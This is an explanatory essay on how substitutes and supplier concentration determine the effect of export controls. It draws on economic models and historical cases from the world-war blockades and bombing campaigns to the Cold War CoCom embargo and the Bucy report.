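# Export controls on commodities and technologies: how substitutes and supplier concentration shape their design

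## What decides whether withholding a good hurts

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale abroad of listed goods, software or know-how, or requires the seller to apply for a licence first. Governments withheld goods from rivals before such rules existed. Britain and its allies blockaded Germany in both world wars. The United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until after the Cold War, and since 2022 the United States has limited China's purchases of the chips that train artificial intelligence (AI). China requires licences for exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. The damage these measures did to their targets ranged from almost none to severe, and much of the difference comes from how easily the target could replace the good and how few suppliers controlled it.

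Export controls overlap with sanctions and embargoes. A sanction is a restriction on trade or finance that a government imposes to punish, pressure or weaken a target. It need not involve goods; freezing a central bank's reserves, for example, is a sanction. An embargo bans all trade with a country, or all trade in a particular good. A single measure can be all three, such as a complete ban on selling turbines to a country that has just invaded its neighbour.

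### Denying a capability or changing a policy

Sometimes the sender, meaning the country that withholds the good, wants the target not to have it. The good might be a faster aircraft, or the machines for a chip factory. The target does not have to agree to anything, and the control is judged by how many units arrived and when. Raising the price is not enough, because an army that pays three times the old price for smuggled chips still has them.

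In other cases the sender wants the target to change a policy, and the tripled price may serve that aim. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) models this as a choice for the target, which complies only if that would hurt it less than losing the goods. The size of the loss therefore limits what the sender can demand. A threat may work without being carried out, but only if the target believes it, and the target may doubt it because the sender would lose sales too.

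Estimates of how much an export ban would hurt a country's economy can mislead when used to judge whether it would cut off military supplies, and vice versa. Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim (2023), in *On the Design of Effective Sanctions*, calculated what bans on exports to Russia would cost its economy, product by product, and explicitly left out the aim of cutting off supplies to its military. Bans could greatly reduce national income while a tank factory still gets every bearing it needs.

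For some controls, the target's alternatives hardly matter. Casey (2023) notes in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, that a government may want only to keep its own firms out of a trade (the United States restricts the export of horses for slaughter) or to signal disapproval by giving up some business.

### Wheat, engines, machines and know-how

In economics, a commodity is a good that is much the same whoever sells it, such as wheat or crude oil, so a buyer who loses one seller only needs to find another with some to spare. Complex products such as jet engines and advanced chips differ from maker to maker, and customers have often designed their own products around one maker's version. Withholding production equipment, the machinery that makes other goods, slows the building of new factories but leaves existing ones running, at least while spare parts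 last.

Know-how is the knowledge needed to design and make a product. A control on know-how has to come before the transfer because engineers keep what they have learned, whereas a country can stop shipping wheat at any time.

US export law draws similar lines but uses its own terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department office that licenses most exports with both civilian and military uses. Its regulations define "technology" as the information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, whether written in a blueprint or spoken in conversation. The drawings for a machine therefore count as technology, but the machine does not. The Export Administration Act of 1979, passed three years after a Pentagon task force urged the government to concentrate on know-how, had already defined technology as know-how "but not the goods themselves" (Overly 1985,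 *Regulation of Critical Technologies under the Export Administration Act of 1979*). The BIS regulations define "commodity" as any article, material or supply except technology and software, so a chipmaking machine is legally a commodity, though it is nothing like one in the economic sense.

Most manufacturing know-how is ordinary, so regulators also have to decide how much of it to control. BIS uses the concept of "required" technology, which covers only the know-how peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. In its example, a product needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Techniques A, B and C together get a manufacturer to 399. Adding D and E takes the product past the threshold, so only D and E are "required".

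### How a target replaces what it has lost, and how long that takes

Hausmann and colleagues list five ways a country can respond when a good is withheld: buying from third countries, switching to other products, drawing on stocks, producing the good at home, and going without. These responses work at very different speeds.

- Stocks help at once and then run out. With machinery the relevant stock is everything already installed, often many years' worth of imports, so a ban on new machines does little to output at first. For that reason Hausmann and colleagues suggest that banning intermediate inputs, the parts and materials a factory uses up, may do more harm in the short run than banning capital goods.
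- Another supplier may take weeks to find for a cargo of wheat, and a year or more for an aircraft part that needs testing and certification. The new supplier also needs spare capacity. Diversion, the movement of a controlled good to a forbidden user through third countries or false buyers, is an illicit version of the same thing.
- Another good will often do the job, but the user may have to change a recipe, retool a production line or redesign the product.
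- Home production is usually slowest. Casey cites A. Baskaran's 2001 study of India's space programme, which concluded that a country willing to invest heavily for fifteen to twenty years will eventually reach a threshold level of capability.
- Doing without is immediate. Users give up the least valuable uses first, so each further unit of shortage costs more than the last.

Suppose a country's factories use 100 special valves a month, all from the countries that impose a ban, and hold 300 in store. The stock lasts three months, and in months four to six the factories are short of all 100. From month seven a firm in a third country sells them 20 a month. After a year and a half engineers have redesigned the machinery to need only 60 a month, which leaves a gap of 40. A domestic plant closes that gap when it opens in the fifth year. Because the harm begins only when the stock runs out and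 shrinks as substitutes appear, the ban would look useless in month two but crushing in month five.

Most calculations cover one point on that path, and *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) covers the beginning. It computes what both sides would lose if all trade between two countries stopped at once, for each of the 3,160 possible pairs among eighty economies. Prices in the model stay fixed. A buyer who loses a supplier turns to its remaining suppliers of the same input, in proportion to what it already bought from them, and some of the lost trade is not replaced. The buyer cannot switch to a different input, such as steel in place of coal. On these assumptions, Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity if their trade with the United States stopped, while the United States would lose about one percent or less. In the median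 pair, one side's loss is more than four times the other's.

Much of this asymmetry comes from size, as Bhattathiripad and Veetil acknowledge, since the same dollar loss is a smaller fraction of a larger economy. The model also doesn't allow time for building factories or redesigning products, so its results can't be used to predict effects five years out.

A target that expects a threat can also begin shifting production home before any ban starts. Clayton and colleagues count this as a second way the sender loses power over time, in addition to the adjustments that follow a cutoff.

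### Putting a number on substitution

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily users can replace one input with another. It is the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If σ is 2 and the price of copper rises one percent relative to that of aluminium, users cut copper use relative to aluminium use by about two percent. If σ is near zero, they hardly adjust.

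The same relation, turned round, gives the effect of a shortage on the price. Suppose σ is constant and the supply of an input falls to a fraction q of its old level, relative to other inputs. Its relative price then rises by the factor

q^(−1/σ)

For a 20 percent fall in supply, q is 0.8. With σ at 2, the price factor is 0.8^(−0.5), or about 1.12, so the input becomes about 12 percent more expensive. With σ at 0.2, the factor is 0.8^(−5), or about 3.05, so the price roughly triples. Hausmann and colleagues assume a σ of 0.2 between the intermediate inputs of a factory, broadly in line with earlier estimates. The same good can have the lower value at first and the higher one later, because σ tends to rise as users get time to redesign.

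### Few suppliers, and whether they act together

Supplier concentration is the degree to which a few firms or countries supply a good. The common measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces to a 1945 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. The index is the sum of the suppliers' squared percentage shares. Ten suppliers with 10 percent each give 10 × 10², or 1,000. Two suppliers with 90 and 10 percent give 8,100 + 100, or 8,200. A single supplier gives the maximum, 10,000.

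A high HHI is only a first indication of vulnerability. The index doesn't measure whether the big suppliers will act together or how fast the small ones could grow. Suppose a target needs 100 units of something a year and buys 45 from each of two large countries and the remaining 10 from several small ones. The HHI is a little over 4,000. If both large countries stop selling, the coalition share (the share of the target's supply that comes from the countries applying the control) is 90 percent. If only one stops, it is 45 percent. The table gives the target's shortage in each case.

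| Coalition share | Outsiders sell no more than before | Outsiders sell half as much again | Outsiders double their sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 90 units | 85 units | 80 units |
| 45 percent | 45 units | 17.5 units | none |

The HHI before the ban is the same in every cell. If the larger coalition withholds the good, outside suppliers would have to sell ten times as much as before to fill the gap, which few industries could manage in a year. But they might manage it if the good is simple and factories stand idle, and then a ban would have little lasting effect even if the coalition held a 90 percent share. US law later turned the question of whether outsiders can fill the gap into a formal test of foreign availability.

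The harm climbs slowly with the coalition share at first and steeply near the top. Hausmann and colleagues derive an approximation for a buyer too small to move world prices. If countries with a share Ω of the target's spending on a product stop selling it, the target's overall price for that product rises by the factor

(1 − Ω)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ, which must be above 1, measures how readily buyers switch between different countries' versions of the same product. It is separate from the elasticity between different inputs and is usually much higher. With σ at 5, the paper's illustrative value, increasing the coalition share from 45 to 55 percent raises the factor from about 1.16 to 1.22. Increasing the share from 85 to 95 percent raises the factor from about 1.61 to 2.11.

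*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) makes the same point for a lay audience, explaining that a target has almost no viable alternative when a coalition controls 95 percent of supply but has meaningful ones at 85 percent. The sender therefore has good reason to put a lot of diplomatic effort into recruiting the last supplier outside its coalition. A small independent supplier also helps the target more than the supplier's output would suggest.

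The value of trade in a good can be a poor guide to how much a ban would hurt. When Hausmann and colleagues ranked about 5,000 products by what a ban would cost Russia, flavouring mixtures for food and drink came ninth, with Russian imports of $354 million, and large aircraft came tenth, with imports of $2.7 billion. The Western coalition and its Asian partners held 79 percent of the Russian market for the flavourings and 16 percent for the aircraft, and buyers could switch suppliers of flavourings much less easily. The ranking considers a ban on each product separately and assumes that no banned goods leak in through third countries. It also measures only economic cost, whereas a government trying to deny Russia a military capability would presumably start with the aircraft.

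A government can enlarge the coalition by persuading others to join or by applying its own law abroad. The foreign direct product rule, as BIS sets it out, extends US export controls to foreign-made goods that are the direct product of specified US technology or software. It also covers goods made in a plant when the plant, or an essential machine in it, is itself such a product. Whether a covered good needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. A foreign firm that depends on such machinery and complies with the rule can count towards the coalition share even though its own government has banned nothing.

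### Four combinations

Wheat has many sellers and is easy to replace. A miller can buy it from exporters on several continents, and a livestock farmer can often feed maize instead, so when one country refuses to sell, it mainly changes who ships to whom.

Natural vanilla also has substitutes, but its supply is concentrated (a high HHI) because Madagascar grows most of the world's crop. Most food makers could switch to synthetic vanillin, so a Malagasy embargo would hurt few buyers other than pastry chefs.

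Diesel, by contrast, has few substitutes but many suppliers. A truck built for diesel runs on very little else, so σ is close to zero for as long as the truck lasts. But refineries in dozens of countries sell the fuel, so a ban does serious harm only if a very large coalition joins it and keeps to it.

The Dutch company ASML makes machines that print circuit patterns onto advanced chips. These machines are hard to replace and have very few suppliers. A stage of a supply chain with both properties is a chokepoint. Clayton and colleagues use the machines as their example of a threat not to sell, and say the threat has force only to the extent that China cannot buy or build close substitutes. Even a slower machine that wastes more silicon may be a good enough substitute for a buyer who cares more about having chips than about their cost.

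## Blockade and bombing in the world wars

Before 1914 many people expected a modern economy to collapse soon after it lost its imports. Ivan Bloch, a Russian banker, estimated in the 1890s that England would run out of food after three months of war, and that civilian hunger would then end the fighting. He concluded that war between industrial powers had become impossible. Some readers concluded instead that a navy could win a war by stopping trade. Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, finds that this view had some influence in the British Admiralty.

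The Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War took effect slowly, and its results were rather unclear. It covered only war goods at first. In March 1915 the Allies widened it to everything bound for German ports, but German buyers could still trade through the Netherlands and Sweden. By 1917 German imports had fallen to about 40 percent of their pre-war volume. Germans spun flax and wood fibre in place of cotton, made nitrates in factories and drank ground acorns instead of coffee. The German armies kept fighting for four years, while hundreds of thousands of civilians died of hunger.

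It is unclear how much of that hunger the blockade caused. Harrison roughly estimates that Germany's food supply fell by 40 trillion calories a year between 1913 and 1917. Lower imports account for 11 trillion of the loss. The other 29 trillion was lost production on German farms, which had given up men, horses and chemicals to the war effort. Since Germany had imported some of its nitrates, the blockade may have caused part of the farm loss too.

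### Schweinfurt and fixed proportions

The belief in fragile economies came back in the 1940s with mathematics behind it. Wassily Leontief, an economist who worked for US intelligence during the Second World War, had developed input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. To predict from such a table what a shortage will do, an analyst usually assumes fixed proportions, meaning that each unit of output needs a set amount of every input. Output is then

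Q = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …)

where x is the quantity of each input available and a is the quantity that one unit of output requires. If a truck takes two tons of steel and 50 bearings, a factory with 200 tons of steel and 2,500 bearings can build 50 trucks, and half of its steel is useless. This is the case in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly zero.

On that assumption, a bomber force should look for an input that many weapons need and few plants make. Harrison and Voth's *War of attrition* (2025) describes how American planners searched for such inputs and chose ball bearings, among others. A ball bearing is a ring of steel balls that lets a shaft turn with little friction, and German aircraft makers alone used 2.4 million a month. Much of Germany's production was in one Bavarian town, Schweinfurt. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey sent a team to examine German plants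 and records as the war ended, and its *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) puts the town's share at about half of German output. *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) puts it at nearly two-thirds, from five plants.

On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, and 36 were lost. The town's bearing output in September was 35 percent of its level before the raid. If Schweinfurt made half of Germany's bearings, the country had lost about a third of its production. If each tank and aircraft also needed a fixed number of bearings, German factories should have built about a third fewer of them once their bearing stocks ran out. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers and did not return for four months.

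The German government used the pause to give one official first call on labour and materials for the bearing industry. Bombs had wrecked the factory buildings but done much less harm to the machine tools inside, so managers could move production to scattered sites. Weapons makers drew on large stocks of bearings, and their engineers redesigned equipment to use other types. Many switched to plain bearings, in which the shaft turns inside a smooth sleeve. In a 1962 study of the raids, the American economist Mancur Olson found that a large proportion of Germany's ball bearings had been used where plain bearings would do.

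Germany also got bearings from Sweden, and the Allies pressed the Swedish government to stop the exports. The Swedish firm SKF owned bearing plants in several countries, including Germany. SKF and its subsidiaries supplied about 58 percent of Germany's bearings over the war, but direct exports from Sweden made up only about 10 percent. The rest of SKF's share came largely from factories in Germany, which the Swedish government could not have closed. Time magazine reported during the war that SKF's plants in Sweden supplied more than half of Germany's bearings, which seems to confuse the company's total with Sweden's exports.

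By the autumn of 1944, bearing production had returned to its old level. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production". German arms output stopped growing for some months in 1943, but Harrison and Voth date the start of that slowdown to the second quarter, before the first Schweinfurt raid.

Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, drew a different conclusion. He said after the war that continuous attacks on the bearing plants would have critically weakened arms production in two months and stopped it in four. Speer was hardly a neutral witness, and the Allies never tested his claim. But the Schweinfurt raids cut supply by only about a third for some months, while Germany had stocks in hand and time to rebuild, so they can't show what a larger and longer loss would have done.

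### Olson on essential goods

Olson generalised the point about bearings in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963). He asked how Britain, more dependent on trade than any other country, came through the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars without famine. The economic historian Mark Harrison summarises the answer in a VoxEU column. Olson wrote that "the type of use", not the type of good, distinguishes a necessity from a luxury. Grain is a necessity when it keeps a miner alive but not when it is fed to a goose for Christmas dinner. A rich country has many luxury uses that it can give up first.

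Olson went further and argued that no good is more essential than any other at the margin, meaning for the last small amount used. If another dollar's worth of food did more for the war effort than another dollar's worth of steel, the government would already have moved labour and shipping from steel to food, until an extra dollar's worth of either helped about equally.

British experience from 1939 to 1945 fits the argument well. Before the war, Britons got nearly two-thirds of their calories from abroad. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the war's first months. Farmers ploughed up grassland to grow crops, which feed more people per hectare than cattle do, and the government rationed luxury foods but never bread or potatoes. The diet became duller and more vegetarian, but calories per person hardly changed. Olson calculated that the changes in farming and diet saved 50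 million tons of shipping capacity, close to two years of peacetime imports other than oil.

But Britain never lost the other half of its food imports. Escorted convoys kept crossing the Atlantic, and from 1943 American shipyards built merchant ships faster than the Germans sank them. The British case therefore shows how a wealthy country copes with a partial loss, and the argument about margins does not apply much beyond that. Suppose a country uses 100 units of some material. Sixty go into uses worth 1 per unit, thirty into uses worth 3 and ten into uses worth 50. If the country gives up the least valuable uses first, losing 50 units reduces the total value by 50. Losing 95 reduces it by 60 + 90 + 250, or 400.

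Olson accepted this limit, and gave Germany's synthetic oil as an example. Germany had little crude oil and made nearly all of its aviation fuel from coal, in a few very large plants. Allied bombers began attacking them in May 1944, and the plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. The Germans put as many as 350,000 men to work on repairs and new sites, and often had a plant running again within days or weeks. But this time the bombers came back. They hit Leuna, the largest plant, 22 times, and it averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Synthetic oil plants were too large and interconnected to be split among sheds and cellars, as a bearing works could be.

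Germany used up its fuel stocks in about six months. In early 1945 its army massed 1,200 tanks to hold a bridgehead on the Vistula, but the tanks had no petrol and Soviet forces overran them.

The same plants made much of Germany's nitrogen, which is used in both fertiliser and explosives. The government ranked these uses as Olson describes, cutting farmers' allocation first and keeping the munitions factories supplied. By the end of 1944 there was almost nothing left to cut from the farmers' allocation, and the factories began filling shells partly with rock salt.

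### The American rubber shortage

Japanese forces took Singapore in February 1942 and soon held almost all of South-East Asia's rubber plantations. The United States, the world's richest economy, lost 97 percent of its natural rubber supply. About 70 percent of its rubber went into tyres, which could not be made from any other material. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field 2026) examines the aftermath, which is a much harder test of Olson's argument than the case of British food.

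The government tried all five of the responses that Hausmann and colleagues list. Its stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,000 long tons (a long ton is slightly more than a metric ton), less than ten months' consumption at the 1941 rate. It signed agreements with 26 governments in Latin America for their wild rubber, which supplied about 5 percent of 1943 consumption. Firestone's plantation in Liberia added about 2 percent. Congress paid for the planting of guayule, a desert shrub that contains latex and takes four years to mature, but farmers eventually ploughed most of it under.

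Using less rubber brought the quickest relief, and consumption fell by half between 1941 and 1942. The government imposed a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour and rationed petrol, though the country had plenty of it, to reduce wear on tyres. Rubber had many of the inessential uses that Olson described, but cutting them did not free enough for an army that was about to invade Europe.

That left synthetic rubber, and the government built 51 plants for about $700 million. The chemistry was well understood, but nobody had much experience making butadiene, the main ingredient, in large quantities. The first butadiene plant opened in April 1943, and the three largest petroleum-based ones did not start until 1944. Plants that made butadiene from alcohol were simpler to build and supplied three-quarters of it up to the Normandy landings in June 1944.

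Synthetic rubber was also a poor substitute for natural rubber. It was less sticky and heated up more when flexed, so manufacturers had to blend the two for almost every product, and milling the blend took up to a third more labour. Aircraft tyres had to be made entirely of natural rubber. Because the two were used in fixed proportions, synthetic rubber was piling up unused by 1944 while stocks of natural rubber ran down. Only 94,000 tons of natural rubber remained at the end of that year, and officials forecast that the United States would run out in 1946 if it had to invade Japan.

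Whether the shortage changed the course of the war is harder to establish. Field argues that it made an invasion of France in 1943 almost impossible, assuming that an earlier invasion would have needed as much extra rubber as the real one did. Landing craft were also scarce. The record does show that a rich country with first-rate chemists and control over its own raw materials took more than two years to get adequate quantities of an inferior substitute.

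Some of that delay was avoidable. Jesse Jones, who ran the main federal lending agencies, doubted that Japan would cut off the supply and cancelled a synthetic rubber programme in February 1941. He also bought slowly for the stockpile, arguing that larger purchases would only drive up the price. Field calculates that buying and storing enough natural rubber to replace all the synthetic would have cost about $780 million, compared with about $2.2 billion to build and run the plants. He assumes that the price would have stayed at 20 cents a pound, which Jones would have disputed, though growers had a lot of idle capacity. The government would have had to buy this rubber before Singapore fell and the supply was cut off.

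### Blockade as attrition

Olson explains why economies survive a shortage but says less about what they give up to do so. Harrison accepts that economies adapt, but adds that each adaptation uses up labour, materials or civilian comfort that the country may need later. In the year to November 1944, Germany relocated 4,100 factories, and the work used more than 70 percent of its available construction materials. According to German sources, dispersing aircraft production lost the industry as much as half of the Messerschmitt fighters it could have built between mid-1943 and early 1944.

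For a long time German civilians bore most of the losses from the bombing. After the war a British survey team compared 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that were almost untouched. Between April 1943 and June 1944, total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7 percent short of output in the others, but war production fell only 6 percent short because local managers had shifted the damage onto civilian industry. German arms output tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944, so judged by tanks and aircraft alone, the bombing would have seemed nearly useless.

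German weapons production collapsed in the second half of 1944. In Harrison's account, civilians had little left to give up, so the damage hit the war effort all at once. The British team attributed much of the collapse to attacks on the railways, which kept coal and parts from reaching factories. Rail shipments fell sharply in the 23 districts that the Allies bombed and held steady in the eight that they didn't, which is good evidence that the bombing caused the drop. The evidence that the drop in shipments reduced weapons production is weaker. It rests on about ten months of data from a period when Germany was losing on every front, and the head of the team, Solly Zuckerman, had argued during the war for bombing the railways.

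The attacks also took years to build up. Harrison measures how long each campaign took to reach a tenth, and then half, of its eventual total.

| Campaign | Months to reach 10 percent | Months to reach 50 percent | Length of the war in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| German sinking of merchant ships, First World War | 14 | 33 | 52 |
| German sinking of merchant ships, Second World War | 10 | 31 | 68 |
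| Allied bombing of the German economy | 47 | 60 | 68 |

Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, concludes that economic warfare and combat make each other more effective. Blockade hurt Germany because the fighting was already consuming its men, fuel and machines. If that is right, wartime results probably overstate how well export controls work in peacetime. A country at peace that loses one input can draw on the rest of its economy to replace it, and it doesn't have to keep resupplying an army in combat.

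### Hirschman on trade as a source of power

While Allied governments were trying to cut off trade, Albert Hirschman, a German-born economist who had fled the Nazis, was studying how a government can gain power by trading more. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, published in 1945, separates two effects. The supply effect is the strength a country draws from imports, such as ore for its steelworks or grain for a wartime store. To protect that strength, a government stockpiles and buys from neighbours or friendly countries whose deliveries an enemy can't easily stop.

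The influence effect comes from a country's ability to stop trade with a partner. If Bulgaria would suffer badly from losing its trade with Germany, German diplomats can ask it for concessions and may never need to state the threat. This power depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how hard it would be to replace or do without. A country can gain such power by buying as well as by selling. A farmer whose tobacco only one country will buy is as exposed as a factory with only one source of oil.

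Hirschman concluded from this that a government that wants influence should give its trading partners a good deal, because a partner that gains little from the trade has little to lose when it ends. Nazi Germany bought farm products from south-eastern Europe, often at prices above the world level, and paid through accounts that the sellers could use only to buy German goods. Growers came to depend on German buyers, and few other countries would match the price.

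The difference in size made the dependence unequal. Suppose a small country exports goods worth 100 million marks a year and sells half of them to Germany, which imports 5 billion marks' worth in all. Those sales make up only 1 percent of Germany's imports. Ending the trade would cause a national crisis in the small country, while Germany would only have to find another source for goods such as tobacco.

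To quantify this, Hirschman built two measures from interwar trade statistics. One shows how concentrated a country's trade is on a few partners. It is the square root of what is now called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated from the shares of trading partners instead of suppliers. A country that sends half of its exports to one buyer and 10 percent to each of five others scores √(2,500 + 500), or about 55, and a country with a single buyer scores 100.

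The other measure shows how far a large country's trade leans towards small partners. In 1925 Germany scored 126 for imports and 158 for exports. Britain scored 111 and 114, and France 93 for both. Germany's trade therefore already leaned towards small countries eight years before Hitler took power, which makes it harder to attribute the pattern of the 1930s to Nazi planning.

Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, supports that objection with archival records of Germany's foreign exchange balances from 1938 to 1940. South-eastern Europe had come to depend on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the regional pattern of German trade looked much as it had in 1913. Trade policy alone extracted little from the smaller countries, and massive exploitation began when the German army occupied them.

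This finding weakens the claim that Germany used trade to plunder its neighbours more than it weakens the theory of influence, since Hirschman's theory would predict good terms for the weaker partner. But the finding also suggests that trade gave Germany less control than its leaders wanted, because they went on to take the rest by force.

Economists largely ignored the book when it appeared. *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* describes its revival under the name of geoeconomics, and the formal models of Clayton and colleagues build on it. Eichengreen points out that, in Hirschman's terms, a target that stockpiles or shifts production home uses its own supply effect against the sender's influence effect.

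### Oil for Japan

Japan in 1941 was about as exposed as Hirschman's theory allows. It had very little oil, its navy could not run on any other fuel, and most of its oil imports came from the United States. The Roosevelt administration began restricting fuel sales in 1940, hoping to stop the war Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. In the summer of 1941 it froze Japanese assets and cut off oil altogether. Britain and the Dutch government in exile, which controlled the oilfields of the East Indies, joined in, so on paper the coalition share was close to complete.

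Japan had oil stocks, so its fleet could keep fighting after the embargo, but only until they ran out. Harrison describes Japan's leaders as having to choose between giving up their ambitions in China and waiting for a slow defeat. They instead chose to seize the oil while they still had enough fuel to do it. In December 1941 Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and invaded South-East Asia.

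Models in which a target weighs complying against losing the goods leave out the option of using force. Harrison argues that the threat of sanctions worked in the 1920s against small countries, such as Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925, because they could not fight back. A great power with a strong army could take the same threat as a sign that its opponents were rich but unready for war, and that it should strike soon. Fear of blockade had a similar effect on Hitler, who wanted Ukraine's farmland so that nobody could starve Germany again.

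Historians can reasonably disagree about how much the embargo explains Japan's move south. Japan was already conquering its neighbours and might have done so anyway. But the embargo clearly gave Japan a reason to act soon, because it was using up fuel that it couldn't replace. More effective controls put more pressure on the target to act quickly. Harrison advises threatening a great power with economic measures only when military forces are ready to back them up.

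The American oil embargo led Japan to seize the oilfields of the East Indies. The same invasion captured the region's rubber plantations, which cut the United States off from nearly all of its rubber supply. Japan then had to carry the oil home by sea. American submarines sank its merchant ships, and by 1944 they had cut off most of its trade with the territories it had occupied. American investigators judged after the war that the blockade alone would have halved Japanese war production by August 1945.

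## The Cold War embargo and the turn from goods to know-how

When the Cold War began, American officials still had wartime powers to control exports, but the Soviet Union could buy many of the same goods in Western Europe, so the United States needed its allies to control exports too. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, started work in Paris in January 1950 and lasted until 1994. CoCom kept its lists and debates secret, but *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) described its workings for the US Congress as far as an outsider could.

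CoCom's first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. West Germany, Canada, Norway and Denmark joined within months, and Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey by 1953. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out to protect their neutrality, though both made goods that CoCom restricted. They usually cooperated informally, but their cooperation was not guaranteed.

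CoCom had no treaty and possibly no founding document. Its members had a gentlemen's agreement to follow rules they had all accepted, so any government could block a decision and none had a legal duty to obey one. At first American money helped hold the group together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with the Eastern bloc came to $1.8 billion. The Battle Act threatened to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the bloc, but no ally ever lost aid under it, partly because the president could waive the penalty. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the bloc was worth more than the American aid.

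CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials, and industrial goods with both civilian and military uses. Members argued mostly about the industrial list. They banned exports of some items on it, limited the quantity of others, and promised only to monitor how buyers used the rest.

| Date | Items under embargo |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
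| July 1958 | 118 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

### How much to withhold

The list more than tripled during the Korean War, while US officials argued about the purpose of the embargo. Some wanted to weaken the whole Soviet economy, since a modern army draws on all of it. Importing a tractor, for example, frees a Soviet factory to build something else, even though the tractor itself may have no military use. According to the historian Alan Dobson, the US Commerce Department in effect treated every good as strategic during the war and argued for a complete embargo, whatever it cost the West.

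Other officials compared what each side gained from trade. Suppose the West sells machine tools for manganese, and the exchange is worth $10 million to the West and $15 million to the Soviet Union. A government that cares only about relative strength would stop it. If Western steelmakers needed the manganese enough to make the exchange worth $20 million to them, the same government should let it continue. In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling argued, according to AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, that a control should reduce the target's military strength by enough to justify the harm to the sender, including any loss of the sender's own strength. A complete embargo fails that test when it stops trade that helps the sender more than the target.

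A narrow embargo made it necessary to decide which goods were strategic, and this was difficult. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, points out that embargoes in both world wars grew to cover almost everything, because very few commodities are irrelevant to a war effort. He argues that if Western leaders believed the Soviet Union was bent on conquest, they should logically have ended all trade with Eastern Europe. West European governments probably held back because they feared the economic and political consequences.

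Olson's work on wartime shortages suggests that it is better to withhold goods the target would find hard to replace, whether or not soldiers use them. CoCom's early lists did not follow this rule consistently, and for a time they even included typewriters.

China faced something much closer to a complete embargo. The United States had cut off its trade with China by December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War (ChinaTalk, *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*). ChinCom, a branch of CoCom, held China to stricter rules than those for the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that ChinCom was meant to punish China for the war, while CoCom was meant for a long technological competition.

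The allies soon wanted to trade more freely with China. A CIA document from about 1957 describes growing pressure since 1954 from Britain, Japan, France and West Germany, much of it on behalf of trading firms. The extra restrictions on China also had a gap, since the Soviet Union could buy goods that the West denied to China and pass them on. The allies ended the extra restrictions in 1957. The United States kept its total embargo, but China could now buy many of the embargoed goods elsewhere.

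### Why the lists grew, and how members got round them

Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, argue that control lists tend to expand even when governments mean to keep them short. CoCom's item counts only partly support this. Its list shrank by more than half after the Korean War and then stayed between about 120 and 160 items for two decades. Most later pressure for expansion came from the United States, which always kept its own longer list.

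Part of the reason was that civilian and military industry overlapped, so officials could nearly always make a case for controlling one more item. Presidents also used controls to punish Soviet conduct, such as the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, and later to obstruct a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. Officials had good reason to fear blame for a sale that helped the Soviet military. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, some rode in trucks from the Kama River plant, which used Western equipment that US officials had considered harmless.

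Members could also ask for exceptions, which their representatives considered at weekly meetings in Paris. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. CoCom rejected only 31 of the 1,087 requests it considered in 1977, and the United States had objected to 30 of the 31. Yet American exporters generated close to half of all requests, mostly for computers. In one case the Nixon administration let a US firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. Lind and Mastanduno write that the machines probably helped Soviet engineers improve missile guidance.

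### The Bucy report

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report, proposed a different way to decide what to control. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired the Pentagon task force that wrote it. Four subcommittees, made up mostly of industry executives, studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. All four concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than products. A country that learns to design and make jet engines, rather than just buying one, can build thousands and use the same skills on the next model.

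The task force complained that licensing officials gave routine product sales as much attention as plans to build a factory. It wanted to free most products from control and concentrate on three kinds of export:

- **Arrays of know-how.** The seller hands over a full set of design and manufacturing information and teaches the buyer to use it. The buyer can then develop products of its own.
- **Manufacturing, inspection and test equipment.** Here the buyer learns little about design but may be able to produce far more. The most important machines are what the task force called keystone equipment.
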